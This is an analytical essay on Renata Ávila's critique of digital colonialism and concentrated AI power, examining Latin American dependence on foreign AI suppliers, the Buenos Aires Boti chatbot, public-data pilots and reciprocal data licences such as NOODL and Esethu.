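# Renata Ávila on the concentration of AI power and public-interest AI for Latin America

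## Renata Ávila's work and her idea of digital colonialism

Renata Ávila is a Guatemalan human rights and technology lawyer. Since 2021 she has headed the Open Knowledge Foundation, a non-profit that promotes open data and knowledge. She argues that a few firms and countries hold most of the power over artificial intelligence, and that Latin America supplies data, labour and minerals and then rents the AI systems built with them. She thinks the region should build open, publicly funded alternatives together. Much of this grows out of her older idea of digital colonialism, in which powerful countries and firms gain control over poorer countries by supplying their digital systems and setting the rules.

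She came to the subject through law, with a first degree from Guatemala and a master's in intellectual property from Turin. The Center for Internet and Society, a French research centre where she is an associate, gives the fullest account of her career. She represented Rigoberta Menchú Tum, the Nobel Peace Prize winner, and other indigenous victims of genocide in Guatemala. She also advised on free expression cases, and her clients included Julian Assange and WikiLeaks. While she worked at Tim Berners-Lee's World Wide Web Foundation, she and Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, led a campaign for human rights online that reached about seventy countries. She became a Stanford fellow in 2020. She co-founded the <A+> Alliance for Inclusive Algorithms, which works for AI that serves women and other groups that designers tend to overlook, and the Progressive International, a network of left-wing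 people and organisations. So she writes as an advocate with open political commitments. She has written about digital colonialism since 2013, according to her speaker's biography for re:publica (2026), a conference in Berlin.

The Foundation she runs dates from 2004. Little and Tsika, in *How can many perspectives share one voice in the Open Knowledge Foundation?*, describe a decentralised network with more than a dozen active chapters, which builds software, teaches data skills and campaigns for openness. Its best-known product is CKAN, a free program that many governments use to publish their data. The Brazilian chapter collects municipal gazettes that are otherwise hard to access and makes them searchable through a public tool. The Foundation is also revising its Open Definition, which states what counts as open, and Ávila was scheduled to present the process for a third version at the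 OFA Symposium (2025).

### The argument of the 2018 essay

Her main early statement is *Digital Sovereignty or Digital Colonialism?* (2018), which she published as Renata Ávila Pinto in the human rights journal SUR. It begins by describing how a few countries, chiefly the United States and China, own the cables, servers and data and employ the most advanced technicians. They also spend heavily on experiments, using both public funds and venture capital, partly to stay ahead and partly to enter new markets. In developing countries, Ávila writes, austerity is the norm. Education and research fall behind, and when a foreign company arrives with a finished product, neither the government nor local investors can match its speed or resources.

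The company then fills the gap. Ávila's example is the race between Google, Facebook, SpaceX and OneWeb to connect people who had no internet access. The connection often came bundled with particular devices, software and a limited set of websites, under long private contracts that gave the provider full access to users' data. Many of the countries concerned had weak privacy laws or none. Ávila already saw that this data would go into machine learning. She wrote that user data is its basic raw material, once a company adds algorithms and computing power.

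Governments become dependent in a similar way. Few suppliers can equip a public administration at a price it can afford, and procurement rules usually favour the lowest bid. She argues that international trade rules also expose a government to legal action if it favours domestic firms. Once the tax office or the border post runs on a foreign system, the supplier can change the terms of use or suspend the service, and its home government can press it to do so. As evidence that companies give in to such pressure, she cites the decision by Visa, MasterCard, PayPal and others to block payments to WikiLeaks, a client of hers. WikiLeaks is not a state, so Cuba is a better example for her purpose. The US embargo restricts Cuba's access to software licences and security updates, which is partly why Cuba wrote its own operating system.

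The first step in the essay's argument is plausible but unmeasured, because the essay gives no spending figures for either group of countries. The legal step is weaker than the first.

 

Ávila names three trade agreements as threats. The United States left one of them, the Trans-Pacific Partnership, in 2017, though Chile, Mexico and Peru signed the version that went ahead without it. Negotiators never concluded the other two. Her own history of free software in the region is also hard to reconcile with a legal blockade. Brazil and Venezuela adopted rules in 2004 to move government systems to free software, which anyone may run, study, change and share. Ecuador followed in 2008, and Uruguay and Bolivia in 2013. She reports that users expected the speed and polish of commercial products, and that the projects struggled to pay for themselves. Those difficulties fit her point about money and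 skills better than her point about trade law.

As remedies, Ávila proposes that constitutions guarantee state control over critical technology and that governments fund a long-term strategy covering school curricula, local research and exchange between countries of the Global South. In the meantime, she argues, the state can at least require open standards and free software in what it buys.

### What makes the dependence colonial

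In a 2018 interview with the Internet Health Report, Ávila defined digital colonialism as "the new deployment of a quasi-imperial power over a vast number of people". These people have not given explicit consent, and the dominant power sets the rules, designs and languages they live with. She does not apply the term to poor countries' imports of goods such as buses and medicines. Her example is an experiment in late 2017, when Facebook changed its news feed in six countries, including Guatemala and Bolivia, without asking users. Visits to the pages of local publications dropped at once.

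Digital services differ from ordinary imports because the supplier keeps running them after the sale. A city that buys a fleet of buses owns it, and the manufacturer cannot redraw the routes the following year. But the supplier of a digital service can change it for a whole country overnight, may keep the records abroad under foreign law, and can learn from every use. Ávila uses the term "data extractivism" when a supplier takes data from a population to build products elsewhere and returns little of the value.

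Ávila argues that agreement means little when there is only one practical offer, but she takes seriously the objection that users signed up and governments signed contracts without military force. She told the interviewer that many villagers in Guatemala have no other way to get information from outside, and that a campaign against free connectivity could cut them off, at least for a time. She called this an ethical dilemma and compared the limited internet on offer to a subsistence diet. The comparison doesn't fully resolve the dilemma, because a subsistence diet is better than none. Her complaint is therefore strongest where a public network would otherwise have been built, and by her own account governments could not keep up with the companies.

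A reader who thinks "digital colonialism" is too strong a term can still accept Ávila's argument about dependence, which makes up most of the essay. The essay's title ends in a question mark, and one passage speaks of a domination "close to colonialism", but the first section heading and the last sentence use "digital colonialism" without reservation, as does the interview. *Governable Stacks against Digital Colonialism* lists other critics who have used the term since 2016.

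### AI as a tool for correcting inequality

Ávila does not oppose the technology itself. In Stanford HAI's *Renata Avila* (2021), an interview from her fellowship at the university's institute for human-centred AI, she called technology a superpower and complained that very few people talk about using it "to massively correct societal problems". In 2020 she helped recruit a network of researchers, mostly women and mostly from the Global South, for the <A+> Alliance to work on prototypes that public institutions could adopt.

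She gave two examples. In the first, suppose a country's banks lend only to property owners, and men own 95 per cent of the land. Changing the lending rules would help women slowly, but she thinks a credit-scoring system designed to offset past exclusion could quickly increase the amount of property women own, and women who own their homes are harder to evict. The second example is cash benefits, which many countries pay to men because women often lack identity papers. Software trained on those records will repeat the pattern unless someone first collects better data.

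She only sketches both examples and reports no system that had produced such results. In both, the obstacle is a rule or a missing document, which a government could fix without AI. She argues for AI because it can work quickly and in fine detail, but her argument depends on the state wanting the outcome. She also wants the people affected to take part when engineers design the system, and she acknowledges that this makes the work slower and more expensive.

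### One chatbot, layer by layer

An AI service depends on a series of layers that engineers call the AI stack, from chips and data centres through data and models to the application that people use. Boti, the chatbot of the city of Buenos Aires, is a useful example of where dependence can enter, because both the city and its suppliers have described it. In *Meet Boti*, Rappan, Blasi and colleagues present a pilot version that the city built with Amazon to answer questions about government procedures.

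The application is the top layer. A resident who wants to renew a driving licence sends a message on WhatsApp, which belongs to Meta. Ferreyra (2024), in *Boti*, an independent study for the digital rights group Derechos Digitales, found that the city had also hired a private contractor, Botmaker, to develop and maintain the chatbot. The WhatsApp channel could handle 200 messages a second. When the city opened vaccination appointments during the pandemic, demand exceeded that limit and the channel broke down. Restoring it took a long time.

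The pilot stores the city website's descriptions of more than 1,300 procedures in Amazon's storage systems. A model from the Canadian company Cohere converts summaries of the procedures into numbers, so that the program can find the ones closest in meaning to the question. When procedures are easy to confuse, such as renewing a licence and reprinting one, a language model compares the candidates and picks the best match. The program then fetches the full text and writes a short reply in the local Spanish.

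The model layer is the trained system that does this comparing and writing. Rappan and colleagues tested three Claude models from the American company Anthropic on the comparison step. The best model put the right procedure first 98.9 per cent of the time, on 1,908 questions the team had generated for the test. The city rents access to these models. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and run it on machines of their choice, so a supplier cannot switch off a copy the city already holds.

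The city would still need the bottom layer, compute, which consists of the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Boti's pilot uses the cloud of Amazon, a hyperscaler, meaning a company that runs very large cloud data centres. In its account of the pilot, Amazon doesn't name the chips or the location.

Boti supports Ávila's argument about dependence on foreign companies better than her argument about data extractivism. Foreign companies supply almost every layer except the text of the procedures, and Ferreyra notes that the city cannot change how the chatbot's language engine works internally. But the city has had some choice among suppliers. A tourism version runs on OpenAI's models in Microsoft's cloud, according to Microsoft's *Buenos Aires City* (2025), and older functions used Google for speech. The city told Ferreyra in 2024 that it gives users' information to third parties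 only when the law requires it. Ferreyra doubted that the city fully met its duties on consent and security, a criticism of the city's own conduct as much as its suppliers'.

Ávila's alternative to renting is the digital commons, meaning shared digital resources that a community produces, maintains and governs by its own rules. Wikipedia is a familiar example, since its volunteers write the articles and decide how to settle disputes about them. Free access alone does not make a commons, because a government can put a dataset online for everyone without giving users any say in what it collects.

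Her own organisation is now building chatbots for governments as well. Open Knowledge Foundation's *Brazil and OKFN partner to enable citizens to ‘talk’ to national data* (2026) announced a pilot with Brazil's Office of the Comptroller General, and a sister project in Uruguay began a month later. An open connector lets a language model query the official data directly, so each answer links back to its source. The design does not tie the government to one model. Ávila said of the project that public data "is critical infrastructure for a nation".

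The early results are modest. Open Knowledge Foundation's *MCP for open data portals* (2026) reports that the connection worked but that explaining the data to the model took longer than the coding. When asked about changes in Uruguay's energy figures, the system cited "climate factors", although the dataset held no climate data, and a human reviewer caught the error. The Foundation has not named the model used in the pilots or the machines it ran on. A government that can switch models depends less on any one supplier, but someone still has to provide a model and the compute to run it.

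### Before and after the generative AI boom

Most of the texts above are older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The SUR essay and the *Internet Health Report* interview date from 2018, the Stanford interview from 2021, and her working paper on regional cooperation from October 2022. The two government pilots and her March 2026 article with Ramya Chandrasekhar on the limits of open AI came after the boom.

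The gap in time affects how much we can conclude from the older texts. In 2018 Ávila was writing about social networks, cheap phones and the competition for people who were still offline, and she treated AI mainly as something companies would make from users' data. Her account of governments that run on systems they do not control applies to Boti with little change. Her account of free connectivity applies less well, because a city that rents a language model is a paying customer with lawyers, unlike a villager with a free phone plan.

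Her tone has changed too. In *Renata Ávila* (2019), an interview for the CCCB, a cultural centre in Barcelona, she said that the promise of an open internet had been a trap. She is less certain about generative AI. In Little and Tsika's *How can open principles become open practice?*, she says that learning about it is harder than learning about data used to be, and that she is "always suspicious of anyone who claims authority on the topic". The Foundation's response is four experimental pilots, in which organisations work out for themselves whether they can rely on AI and how to tell others that they use it.

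## Her case that a few firms and countries control AI, and the evidence

Ávila argues that Latin American governments have come to depend on foreign platforms, that AI companies use data and labour they do not properly pay for, and that poor people will suffer most as a result. She has good examples of the dependence and a mixed case on data and labour, but her claim about the poor is mostly a warning.

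### From free software to foreign platforms

Latin America began the century with ambitious public digital policies, as Ávila recounts in her October 2022 working paper, *Por una transición digital incluyente y justa, desde Latinoamérica al mundo*. In Guatemala, the Academy of Mayan Languages translated free word processors into Mayan languages, starting with K'iche' in 2005. Uruguay's Plan Ceibal set out in 2007 to give every schoolchild and teacher a laptop with free software, and Ávila cites research finding that it narrowed digital inequality in the poorest homes. She also quotes an estimate that free software was saving Brazil's public sector €752 million a year in licences in 2006.

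Then governments changed, and the new ones took Silicon Valley as their model. In 2016, under President Mauricio Macri, Argentina adopted Facebook at Work, a version of the social network for employers, as the public sector's communication platform. El Salvador handed its state schools' entire digital platform to Google, made the company's classroom software compulsory and trained teachers to use it. Ávila objects that such arrangements move public files and users' records into another country's jurisdiction. She thinks the free training works as a loyalty programme, since officials learn one company's products. Many of the contracts run for several years, and a government that ends one early risks an international trade dispute.

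Neither case involved AI, but what happened to Facebook at Work supports part of her worry. Meta renamed it Workplace and announced in 2024 that it would close the service, so its remaining customers had to find a replacement. A government that uses free software can keep an abandoned program running itself or pay someone to maintain it.

El Salvador fits her argument less well. According to the ministry notice she cites, from June 2020, early in the pandemic, 30,000 teachers had earned certificates in Google's classroom software. A ministry probably could not have built its own platform and trained that many people in the same time. Ávila concedes that foreign services sometimes work better than what they replace.

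Her evidence for a general move away from free software is thin. She cites the security company Kaspersky for the figure that less than 10 per cent of government operating systems were free software in 2020, but gives no earlier figure to compare it with. By her own account, governments in the region are also responsible for much of the decline. A new government can end a public system as suddenly as a company can withdraw a rented one. She describes public programmes across the region that ended when a new government came in, and says that Brazil's free software effort stopped after Jair Bolsonaro took power.

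### Open code, free articles and piecework

AI companies build on a great deal of work they did not pay for. In *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means*, Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026) point to free software libraries for building models, such as PyTorch, TensorFlow and scikit-learn, and to the openly licensed text that companies use in training. They write that volunteers often maintain such resources for years, while large companies use them "at zero cost" and spend their own money on data centres and applications.

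Two of the three libraries fit the complaint poorly. Google created TensorFlow, Facebook created PyTorch, and both companies gave the code away. A start-up in Bogotá can also use them for free. The complaint applies much better to volunteers who maintain small but essential programs.

To show how much open code is worth, Chandrasekhar and Ávila quote an estimate of $8.8 trillion from *The Value of Open Source Software*, a 2024 Harvard Business School working paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou. The three economists estimated that paying programmers to write the most widely used open-source software once would cost about $4.15 billion. They estimated that if open source did not exist and each firm had to write its own replacements, the total would be $8.8 trillion, about two thousand times as much, because so many firms use the same code. Firms would then spend 3.5 times more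 on software than they do now, by their calculation.

Both figures cover all software, not just AI. The $8.8 trillion is also a high estimate of what firms would lose, since many would buy a shared product rather than write their own. It measures the benefit to everyone who uses open code, including Latin American governments, so it can't be used to calculate how much AI companies have taken from anyone.

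Wikipedia is a clearer case. Copying an article takes nothing away from other readers, but the companies' crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically, put a load on servers that someone has to pay for. Chandrasekhar and Ávila report that Wikipedia has faced an overwhelming amount of this traffic and has begun to charge AI companies for direct access to its data. The companies are paying for delivery, since the articles remain free to reuse.

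The two writers say much less about data annotators, the people who label images or grade a model's answers for use in training. They call a "relaxed regulatory environment for crowdsourced data annotation" poor compensation for the countries involved, and give no figures for pay or conditions. Ávila's 2022 paper has more on people who find work through digital platforms. In her account, they lose stable incomes, work under close surveillance and find labour rights almost impossible to enforce, while the state pays for the damage to their health. This account comes from a section she labels a dystopian scenario, and she cites no survey of such workers for it.

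Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote a book about OpenAI, independently makes a similar argument. She told the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, that calling poor countries "data rich" invites wealthy ones to extract their data, minerals and labour. She sympathises with governments that offer these resources, because a country without capital has little else to bargain with. Hao also quotes the heads of Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, who say companies take people's data and try to "sell it back to us as a service".

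That describes the trade well but leaves out how much the data was worth. A model learns from so much text that any one country's contribution may have added little to the model's price. The country's loss might be larger if the data could have supported a local product, but that would require someone in the country who could use it.

### Harm to the poor

In the same dystopian section, Ávila imagines governments using AI to control their poorest citizens, who submit to intense monitoring to receive benefits and have no effective way to challenge a decision. Technology companies test new products on them and take local data to train systems for the rest of the world. She is describing what could happen if the region did not change course, not reporting a finding.

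She starts from real events. Honduras allowed Próspera, a private zone that can write its own rules, and El Salvador adopted bitcoin. These support her view that governments in the region will let outsiders experiment on their populations, but neither was a test of AI or of welfare software. Facebook's 2017 news feed experiment is closer to a product trial without consent, though the damage she described was to local publications. On AI in welfare, her paper mentions Costa Rica's work with the Inter-American Development Bank, which she counts as progress.

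The better documented harm in the paper comes from governments. Ávila cites journalists who found governments from Mexico to Brazil using surveillance technology against protesters, judges, reporters and political opponents. Foreign companies sold some of these tools, but a government that built its own could use them in the same way, so local control of the technology would not prevent this abuse.

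One reason to take her warning about welfare seriously, even without cases, is that when a supplier keeps its code secret, a family that loses a benefit cannot find out why and researchers cannot count the errors. To test her warning, a government would have to publish how many people its software turned down, how many appealed and how many won.

### How concentrated AI is in 2026

Ávila's claim that a few firms and countries lead in AI is true. In December 2026 the strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best open-weight models are Chinese. But these are a small group of rivals rather than a single supplier. Her own 2022 paper describes the Latin American market's suppliers as fairly diverse, and Buenos Aires has used models from several companies for its chatbot, Boti.

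The region's own position is weak. The best measurements come from *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (ILIA) 2025* (Soto, Durán and colleagues, 2026), an index of 19 countries by Chile's national AI centre and ECLAC, the United Nations economic commission for Latin America and the Caribbean. It reports the following shares of the world total.

| Measure | Latin America and the Caribbean |
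|---|---|
| Population | 8.8% |
| Economic output | 6.6% |
| Investment in AI | 1.12% |
| Downloads of generative AI apps | 15–20% |

The region therefore attracts about a sixth of the AI investment expected for the size of its economy, but accounts for about twice the downloads of these apps expected for its population. Download counts don't measure how often people use an app or whether they pay for it. Even so, these are the best numbers available to support Ávila's view that the region uses AI but owns little of it.

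Compute is even more uneven within the region. Soto and colleagues report about 121,000 teraflops, a measure of computing speed, for Brazil, 8,582 for Argentina and 7,235 for Mexico. They put Brazil's share above 90 per cent, although these three figures alone imply at most about 88. More than half of the countries have no high-performance computing. The 2026 edition of the index puts Brazil's share of the region's processing capacity at 92 per cent, according to El Español's *Chile lidera la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2026).

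Even Brazil has little computing capacity by world standards. TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026) reports from the launch of the new edition that Germany has 29 times as much, yet Germany doesn't make any of the leading models either. A Latin American country could therefore multiply its compute many times over and still rent the best systems from abroad.

AI talent is also concentrated. The gap between the region's AI skills and the world average has widened faster since 2022, and Brazil and Mexico together have 68 per cent of the region's active AI researchers. On the index's scale, the region scores about four times as high for general AI literacy as for specialist talent. Soto and colleagues warn that without specialists the region may become a consumer of AI with little influence over the technology's development.

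They found that Latin American institutions produce large amounts of data, but much of it is not available for building AI, and 15 of the 19 countries score below 50 out of 100 on availability. This complicates the argument about extraction, because foreign companies did not cause most of the problem. A government that never publishes its data in usable form cannot build much with it, regardless of who else has a copy.

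The European Union paid for the index, and Google and Amazon's cloud division were partners in it. Both companies sell AI services in the region and would benefit from wider adoption. I doubt this distorts the basic counts, but a low investment figure serves the interests of companies selling cloud services as well as supporting Ávila's argument.

### The case for adopting foreign AI

Her opponents can begin by arguing that waiting to adopt AI would hurt the region's economies. These grew by about 1 per cent a year between 2015 and 2024, the slowest pace in seven decades, according to ECLAC's foreword to the 2025 index. ABC Color's *La productividad regional cayó 0,4% anual* (2026) reports that regional productivity has been falling by 0.4 per cent a year. Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, said in September 2026 that AI could raise labour productivity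 in its Latin American members by 13 to 53 per cent over ten years (ABC Color, *Países latinoamericanos de la OCDE pueden aumentar su productividad*, 2026).

Spread evenly, that is between 1.2 and 4.3 per cent a year. Even at the low end, a country that gained nothing from AI for five years while it built its own systems would be about 6 per cent less productive than one that had rented AI systems from the start. The wide range shows how uncertain the forecast is. The Inter-American Development Bank also expects gains, but only if countries close their gaps in skills, digital infrastructure, investment and institutional capacity.

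On this view, the region's main problem is that too few firms use AI. The 2026 index estimates that 27.6 per cent of large companies, 12.8 per cent of medium-sized ones and 6.8 per cent of small ones have adopted it, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Latin America and the Caribbean urged to take ownership of artificial intelligence* (2026). A small manufacturer that needs help with invoices or export paperwork has little to gain from waiting for a national model. ECLAC itself warned in December that the region is losing its chance to use AI to escape low productivity, according to the headline of Jornal de Brasília's *América Latina perde a chance de usar IA* (2026).

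A shortage of chips may not be what holds these firms back either. Raúl Katz, a telecommunications economist formerly at Columbia University, said at the index's launch that the region has enough computing capacity to meet expected demand for inference, or running already trained models, until around the end of the decade. He was more worried that universities do not produce the professionals the work will require, TeleSemana reports. If he is right, money for a large national model might be better spent on training professionals and helping small firms adopt existing AI.

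Foreign infrastructure can also protect public services. The 2025 index describes how Amazon's cloud kept the courts of Rio Grande do Sul, in southern Brazil, running after a catastrophic flood. Amazon was a partner in the publication, so the example is hardly neutral. But storing copies of data far away has a real advantage here, which counts against Ávila's objection to foreign data centres.

Payal Arora, a digital anthropologist at Utrecht University, reports in *From Pessimism to Promise* (2024) that young people in the Global South are often optimistic about AI and other digital tools, and she criticises Western commentators for being pessimistic on their behalf. Latin America's large share of app downloads fits her account. This optimism is evidence that people see a use for the technology now, and a critic who calls them victims should explain why those people disagree. It is much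 weaker evidence about what their governments will pay in ten years.

### Whether use without control pays over time

Ávila does not oppose the use of AI in the region, and few of her opponents want governments to be dependent on one supplier. ECLAC officials take a position between hers and theirs. José Manuel Salazar-Xirinachs, who heads the commission, warned that "passive incorporation" could deepen dependence and widen inequality, the Jamaica Gleaner reports. His colleague Marco Llinás said that Latin America does not need to take part in every stage of AI production and should concentrate on what it does best, such as applications for farming. In 24 Horas' *América Latina busca estrechar colaboración para dar impulso a la IA* (2026), Llinás also advises countries to buy from several suppliers and keep some control over the data in the centres they host.

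The underlying disagreement is about whether using AI without controlling it leaves a country better off after ten years or so. That depends largely on how renting AI affects the country's ability to build it later. Renting could help if local engineers learn from foreign systems, start companies and move to a cheaper supplier when one appears. It could do lasting damage if staff learn only one company's tools, local suppliers lose their customers and records become too expensive to move. Both outcomes are plausible, and the index can't show which is right because it counts chips, courses and downloads but doesn't measure who kept the gains.

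Researchers could get better data by following the same public bodies through several contract renewals. They would need to record the price at each renewal, the cost and time of any move to another supplier, and the share of the work that went to local firms. They could then compare bodies that rent closed systems with similar ones that can change their software. Steady prices and growing local firms among the renters would count heavily against Ávila. If bills instead rose after the records moved abroad, and local firms disappeared, she would have the evidence that her two main examples lack.

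Researchers could compare the output of private firms that adopted foreign AI with that of similar firms that did not, over several years, and subtract what the adopters paid suppliers abroad from their gains. A large rise in output would still be a reason to adopt foreign AI, even if much of the money left the country. Researchers should report results for small and large firms separately, since the national average could rise while most small businesses gained nothing.

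Uruguay would be a good place to begin. It has run Plan Ceibal since 2007, and TeleSemana reports that it now leads the region in AI adoption among small, medium-sized and large firms. Perhaps years of public investment in digital skills made it easier to use foreign AI well. If so, building domestic capacity and renting foreign AI are less opposed than either side assumes. But Uruguay is also small and relatively rich, which might explain its lead instead, and we can't tell which explanation is right from one country.

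## Why she says open AI is not enough, and what a commons would add

A government that does not want to rent AI can download a free model and run it itself. In their March 2026 article, Chandrasekhar and Ávila welcome open AI but argue that large companies will take most of the benefit unless the people who produce the code and data get something back and have a say. They were responding to the declaration from that February's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the first global AI summit held in the Global South.

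### What the 91 signatories endorsed

Ninety-one countries and international organisations, including the United States, China, Russia and the European Union, endorsed the declaration. In the full text, published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), they favour wide adoption of AI, affordable access to it and better AI literacy. They think open-source applications can help "where appropriate". They also "take note" of several projects, including a Global AI Impact Commons, a platform for copying successful uses of AI from one region to another.

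None of this is binding. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the short text, and no signatory promises any money. An early list of 89 endorsers includes Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Peru, but not Argentina, Colombia or Guatemala, Ávila's home country.

Chandrasekhar and Ávila consider the declaration symbolic at best. They fear that at worst it supports openwashing, which means claiming the merits of openness for a system that stays closed or under private control. They also warn of "commonswashing", in which small countries build shared data and tools in good faith and large AI companies absorb the results into closed products.

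The declaration is non-binding, so it can't do much damage by itself. The spending around the summit is better evidence for Chandrasekhar and Ávila's fear. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported a $200 billion boost alongside the declaration. Open source got a favourable mention, but Chandrasekhar and Ávila note that India's budget gave foreign hyperscalers tax breaks for data centres.

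### Copying a model and having a say in it

The article's argument depends on a distinction between openness and a commons. Anyone can copy, run and change an open resource. Open source AI is more open than an open-weight model because the developer also releases the code and enough information about the training data for others to study and rebuild the system. In a commons, value also returns to the communities that produced the resource, and they have a say in how it is developed and maintained and which uses are unacceptable.

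For example, anyone in Lima can download an open-weight model and adapt it to Quechua. But only the developer decides whether to release another open version and whether that version will handle Quechua better.

Gimpel and Taneja (2026) work for the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which keeps a register of open technology for development. They agree that openness without good governance is a "hollow term". They quote an Indian start-up founder who says that open source lowers the barriers for local developers, but that large technology companies still gain disproportionately because they have more resources.

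This conflicts with the current Open Definition, which Ávila's own Foundation maintains. Under that definition, an open licence may not discriminate against any person or group, so a licence that asks more of rich users than of poor ones would not count as open unless the third version changes the rule.

### One language under two licences

Speakers of Dholuo, a language of about five million people in Kenya, have recorded themselves reading sentences for two collections. One of them, Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0*, has 120 hours from 46 speakers under CC0, a legal tool with which contributors give up their rights. If a company in California downloads the recordings, trains a speech recogniser and sells it to a Kenyan bank, it owes the speakers no payment or credit and need not tell them. A start-up in Kisumu is free to do the same, but it has to find chips and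 engineers first, and by then the bank may have signed with the Californian company.

The second collection is the Maseno Centre for Applied Artificial Intelligence's *DhoNam* (2025). *NOODL An experiment in equitable data licensing* (Tarkowski, 2026) describes the workshops in which people who helped create the collection chose the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL). Chijioke Okorie and Melissa Omino designed the licence with African language communities. Users in developing countries must credit the source and share adaptations on the same terms. Users in high-income countries must first provide a benefit that the community names, such as money, access to computers, joint development or training. The licence still allows commercial use.

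So the Californian company would have to contact the community, agree on the benefit and deliver it before using the recordings, and the speakers would at least know who was using their voices.

A related licence, Esethu, covers ten hours of isiXhosa speech from South Africa. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) sets out its terms: research use is free and African companies pay nothing, while other companies pay a fee that must go towards new recordings. The three sets of terms would affect companies in different countries as follows.

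| Company based in | CC0 | NOODL | Esethu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | No conditions | Credit and share alike | Commercial licence, no fee |
| Uruguay | No conditions | Provide a benefit first | Commercial licence, with fee |
| United States | No conditions | Provide a benefit first | Commercial licence, with fee |
| China | No conditions | Credit and share alike | Commercial licence, with fee |

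NOODL follows the World Bank's income classes, so a start-up in Montevideo would have more obligations than a Chinese technology giant. Tarkowski criticises the exemption for China because many large AI companies are based there. A Latin American community that copied the licence would have to change who is exempt.

Rajab and colleagues show that even a small collection is useful. After training on the isiXhosa recordings, an existing speech model got 31 per cent of words wrong instead of 35.6 per cent. Their financial projection is much less convincing. They expect reinvested fees to expand the collection from 10 hours to as many as 893 within a year. They assume monthly revenue starts at 1 per cent of the original cost and grows by 20 per cent a quarter. If each new hour costs as much as the first ten did, a year of that revenue would pay for fewer than two extra hours.

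### Whether companies would accept the terms

A reciprocal licence could drive users away. A community has bargaining power only while it holds something that a company needs and cannot get more cheaply elsewhere. A company that dislikes the terms for DhoNam can train on the free Common Voice recordings in the same language, or pay for its own recordings. Google's *Introducing WAXAL*, for example, announced an open collection of more than 11,000 hours of speech in 21 African languages, made with African institutions over three years.

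In a presentation, *Legal frictions for the re-use of the open web for AI*, Chandrasekhar (2026) answers the worry about deterrence by arguing that friction is necessary and can be productive. The extra step makes the user deal with the community, which stays invisible under CC0. This is a good reply if the community cares more about control than about how many products support its language. It won't satisfy a Dholuo speaker who just wants a phone that understands her, and who may wait longer for one because a developer gave up.

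Enforcement is harder because the community would have to find out that a company had used its recordings and then sue abroad, and companies often keep their training data secret. Where the law allows training on copyrighted material without permission, as Japan's does in many cases, a licence based on copyright may give the community little to enforce. It is also unclear whether the duty to share alike extends to a model trained on the data. In a piece she wrote alone for Bot Populi, Chandrasekhar acknowledges these legal problems, says that AI firms continue to ignore licence terms, and calls licences only "one tool in the toolbox".

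Their joint article proposes institutions that could do the monitoring and bargaining. In a data cooperative, members own the organisation and vote on who may use their data. In a data trust, people hand the rights over their data to a trustee who must act in their interest. Ávila discussed a version of this on a 2024 panel, according to the French national research centre (CNRS, 2024). Two other panellists, Mélanie Dulong de Rosnay and Yaniv Benhamou, had drafted a standard licence with optional fees and wanted trusts to manage it, much as collecting societies manage musicians' rights. Ávila said such a licence could let people share more data while keeping more control over its use. She also asked for common technical standards so that small groups could use the data too.

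A trust with a staff lawyer can send letters that 46 volunteers cannot, but someone has to pay the lawyer before the first fee arrives, and there are few working examples to learn from. In *AI Commons* (2024), Varon, Costanza-Chock and colleagues mapped 234 groups in Africa, the Americas and Europe that could contribute to an alternative AI ecosystem, but found a "chasm" between criticising AI systems and developing alternatives. NOODL had no significant use beyond DhoNam when Tarkowski wrote in April 2026.

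### Who would pay

Several of the article's other remedies need public money but no licence. Governments could pay the volunteers who maintain open software, as Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency does for programs that many others rely on. Chandrasekhar and Ávila call such schemes "small, palliative" and want other countries to learn from them and expand them. A government in the region could, for instance, pay a programmer in Córdoba to spend two days a week repairing a software library that many ministries use. This would keep the library safe and give its maintainer an income, though Google could still use it for free.

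An AI levy would take money from the companies, and governments would spend it on libraries, archives, museums and AI literacy. The two writers credit the idea to other commentators and suggest no rate. A tax office would not have to prove whose recordings went into which model, but it would have to decide what to tax. A 2 per cent levy on $100 million of local sales, for example, would raise $2 million, which could transform an archive but would pay for very little of a large data centre. Companies might also pass the cost on to local customers.

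The article's third source of money is what governments already spend on the dominant AI companies. Chandrasekhar and Ávila would gradually redirect some of it to preserving local culture and knowledge. But if Buenos Aires cancelled its chatbot contract to improve a library, it would lose the chatbot. The city could keep the service and build skills by hiring a local firm to run it on an open-weight model, but that would not help preserve the archives.

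### Getting local history into AI

Libraries and archives matter to the two writers because models learn mostly from languages and cultures whose people have the money to put their material online. They argue that AI systems will misrepresent or leave out a country that does not digitise its own records.

The Open Knowledge Foundation is trying this on a small scale in Guatemala with AVANCSO, a social science centre whose documents cover forty years of social movements and indigenous communities. The Foundation says that younger researchers tend to look only online or ask an AI system, and that the centre wanted to digitise its papers but did not know how to begin. In the Foundation's *Introducing OKFN's AI Learning Labs* (2026), Ávila said that centres like this hold parts of history that were once censored, and that the facts are missing when young people ask AI about that history.

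This remedy conflicts with her complaint about extraction. Once the archive is online, AI companies can collect it without paying, which is what the two writers object to, but if the archive keeps them out, their models will still lack what it contains. The writers want both representation and reciprocity, and a country can have both only if companies accept terms for material they now take freely. If a country must choose, it is probably worth giving away a censored history, but perhaps not a collection of medical recordings.

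The archive is one of four pilots in the Foundation's AI Learning Labs, which try to provide the different kind of AI literacy the article calls for. Chandrasekhar and Ávila write that most courses present the current industry as the only possible one. They want people to test AI against local needs and be free to reject it. Open Knowledge Foundation's *Announcement of Strategic Funding to Enhance Multilingual, Sector-specific AI Literacy* (2025) describes a plan to place an "AI Catalyst" in each of four organisations to find real needs and train staff in their own language. Open Knowledge Foundation's *AI Learning Labs* lists the other three pilots, which concern peace mediation, a climate chatbot that answers from approved literature, and the connections to public data in Brazil and Uruguay.

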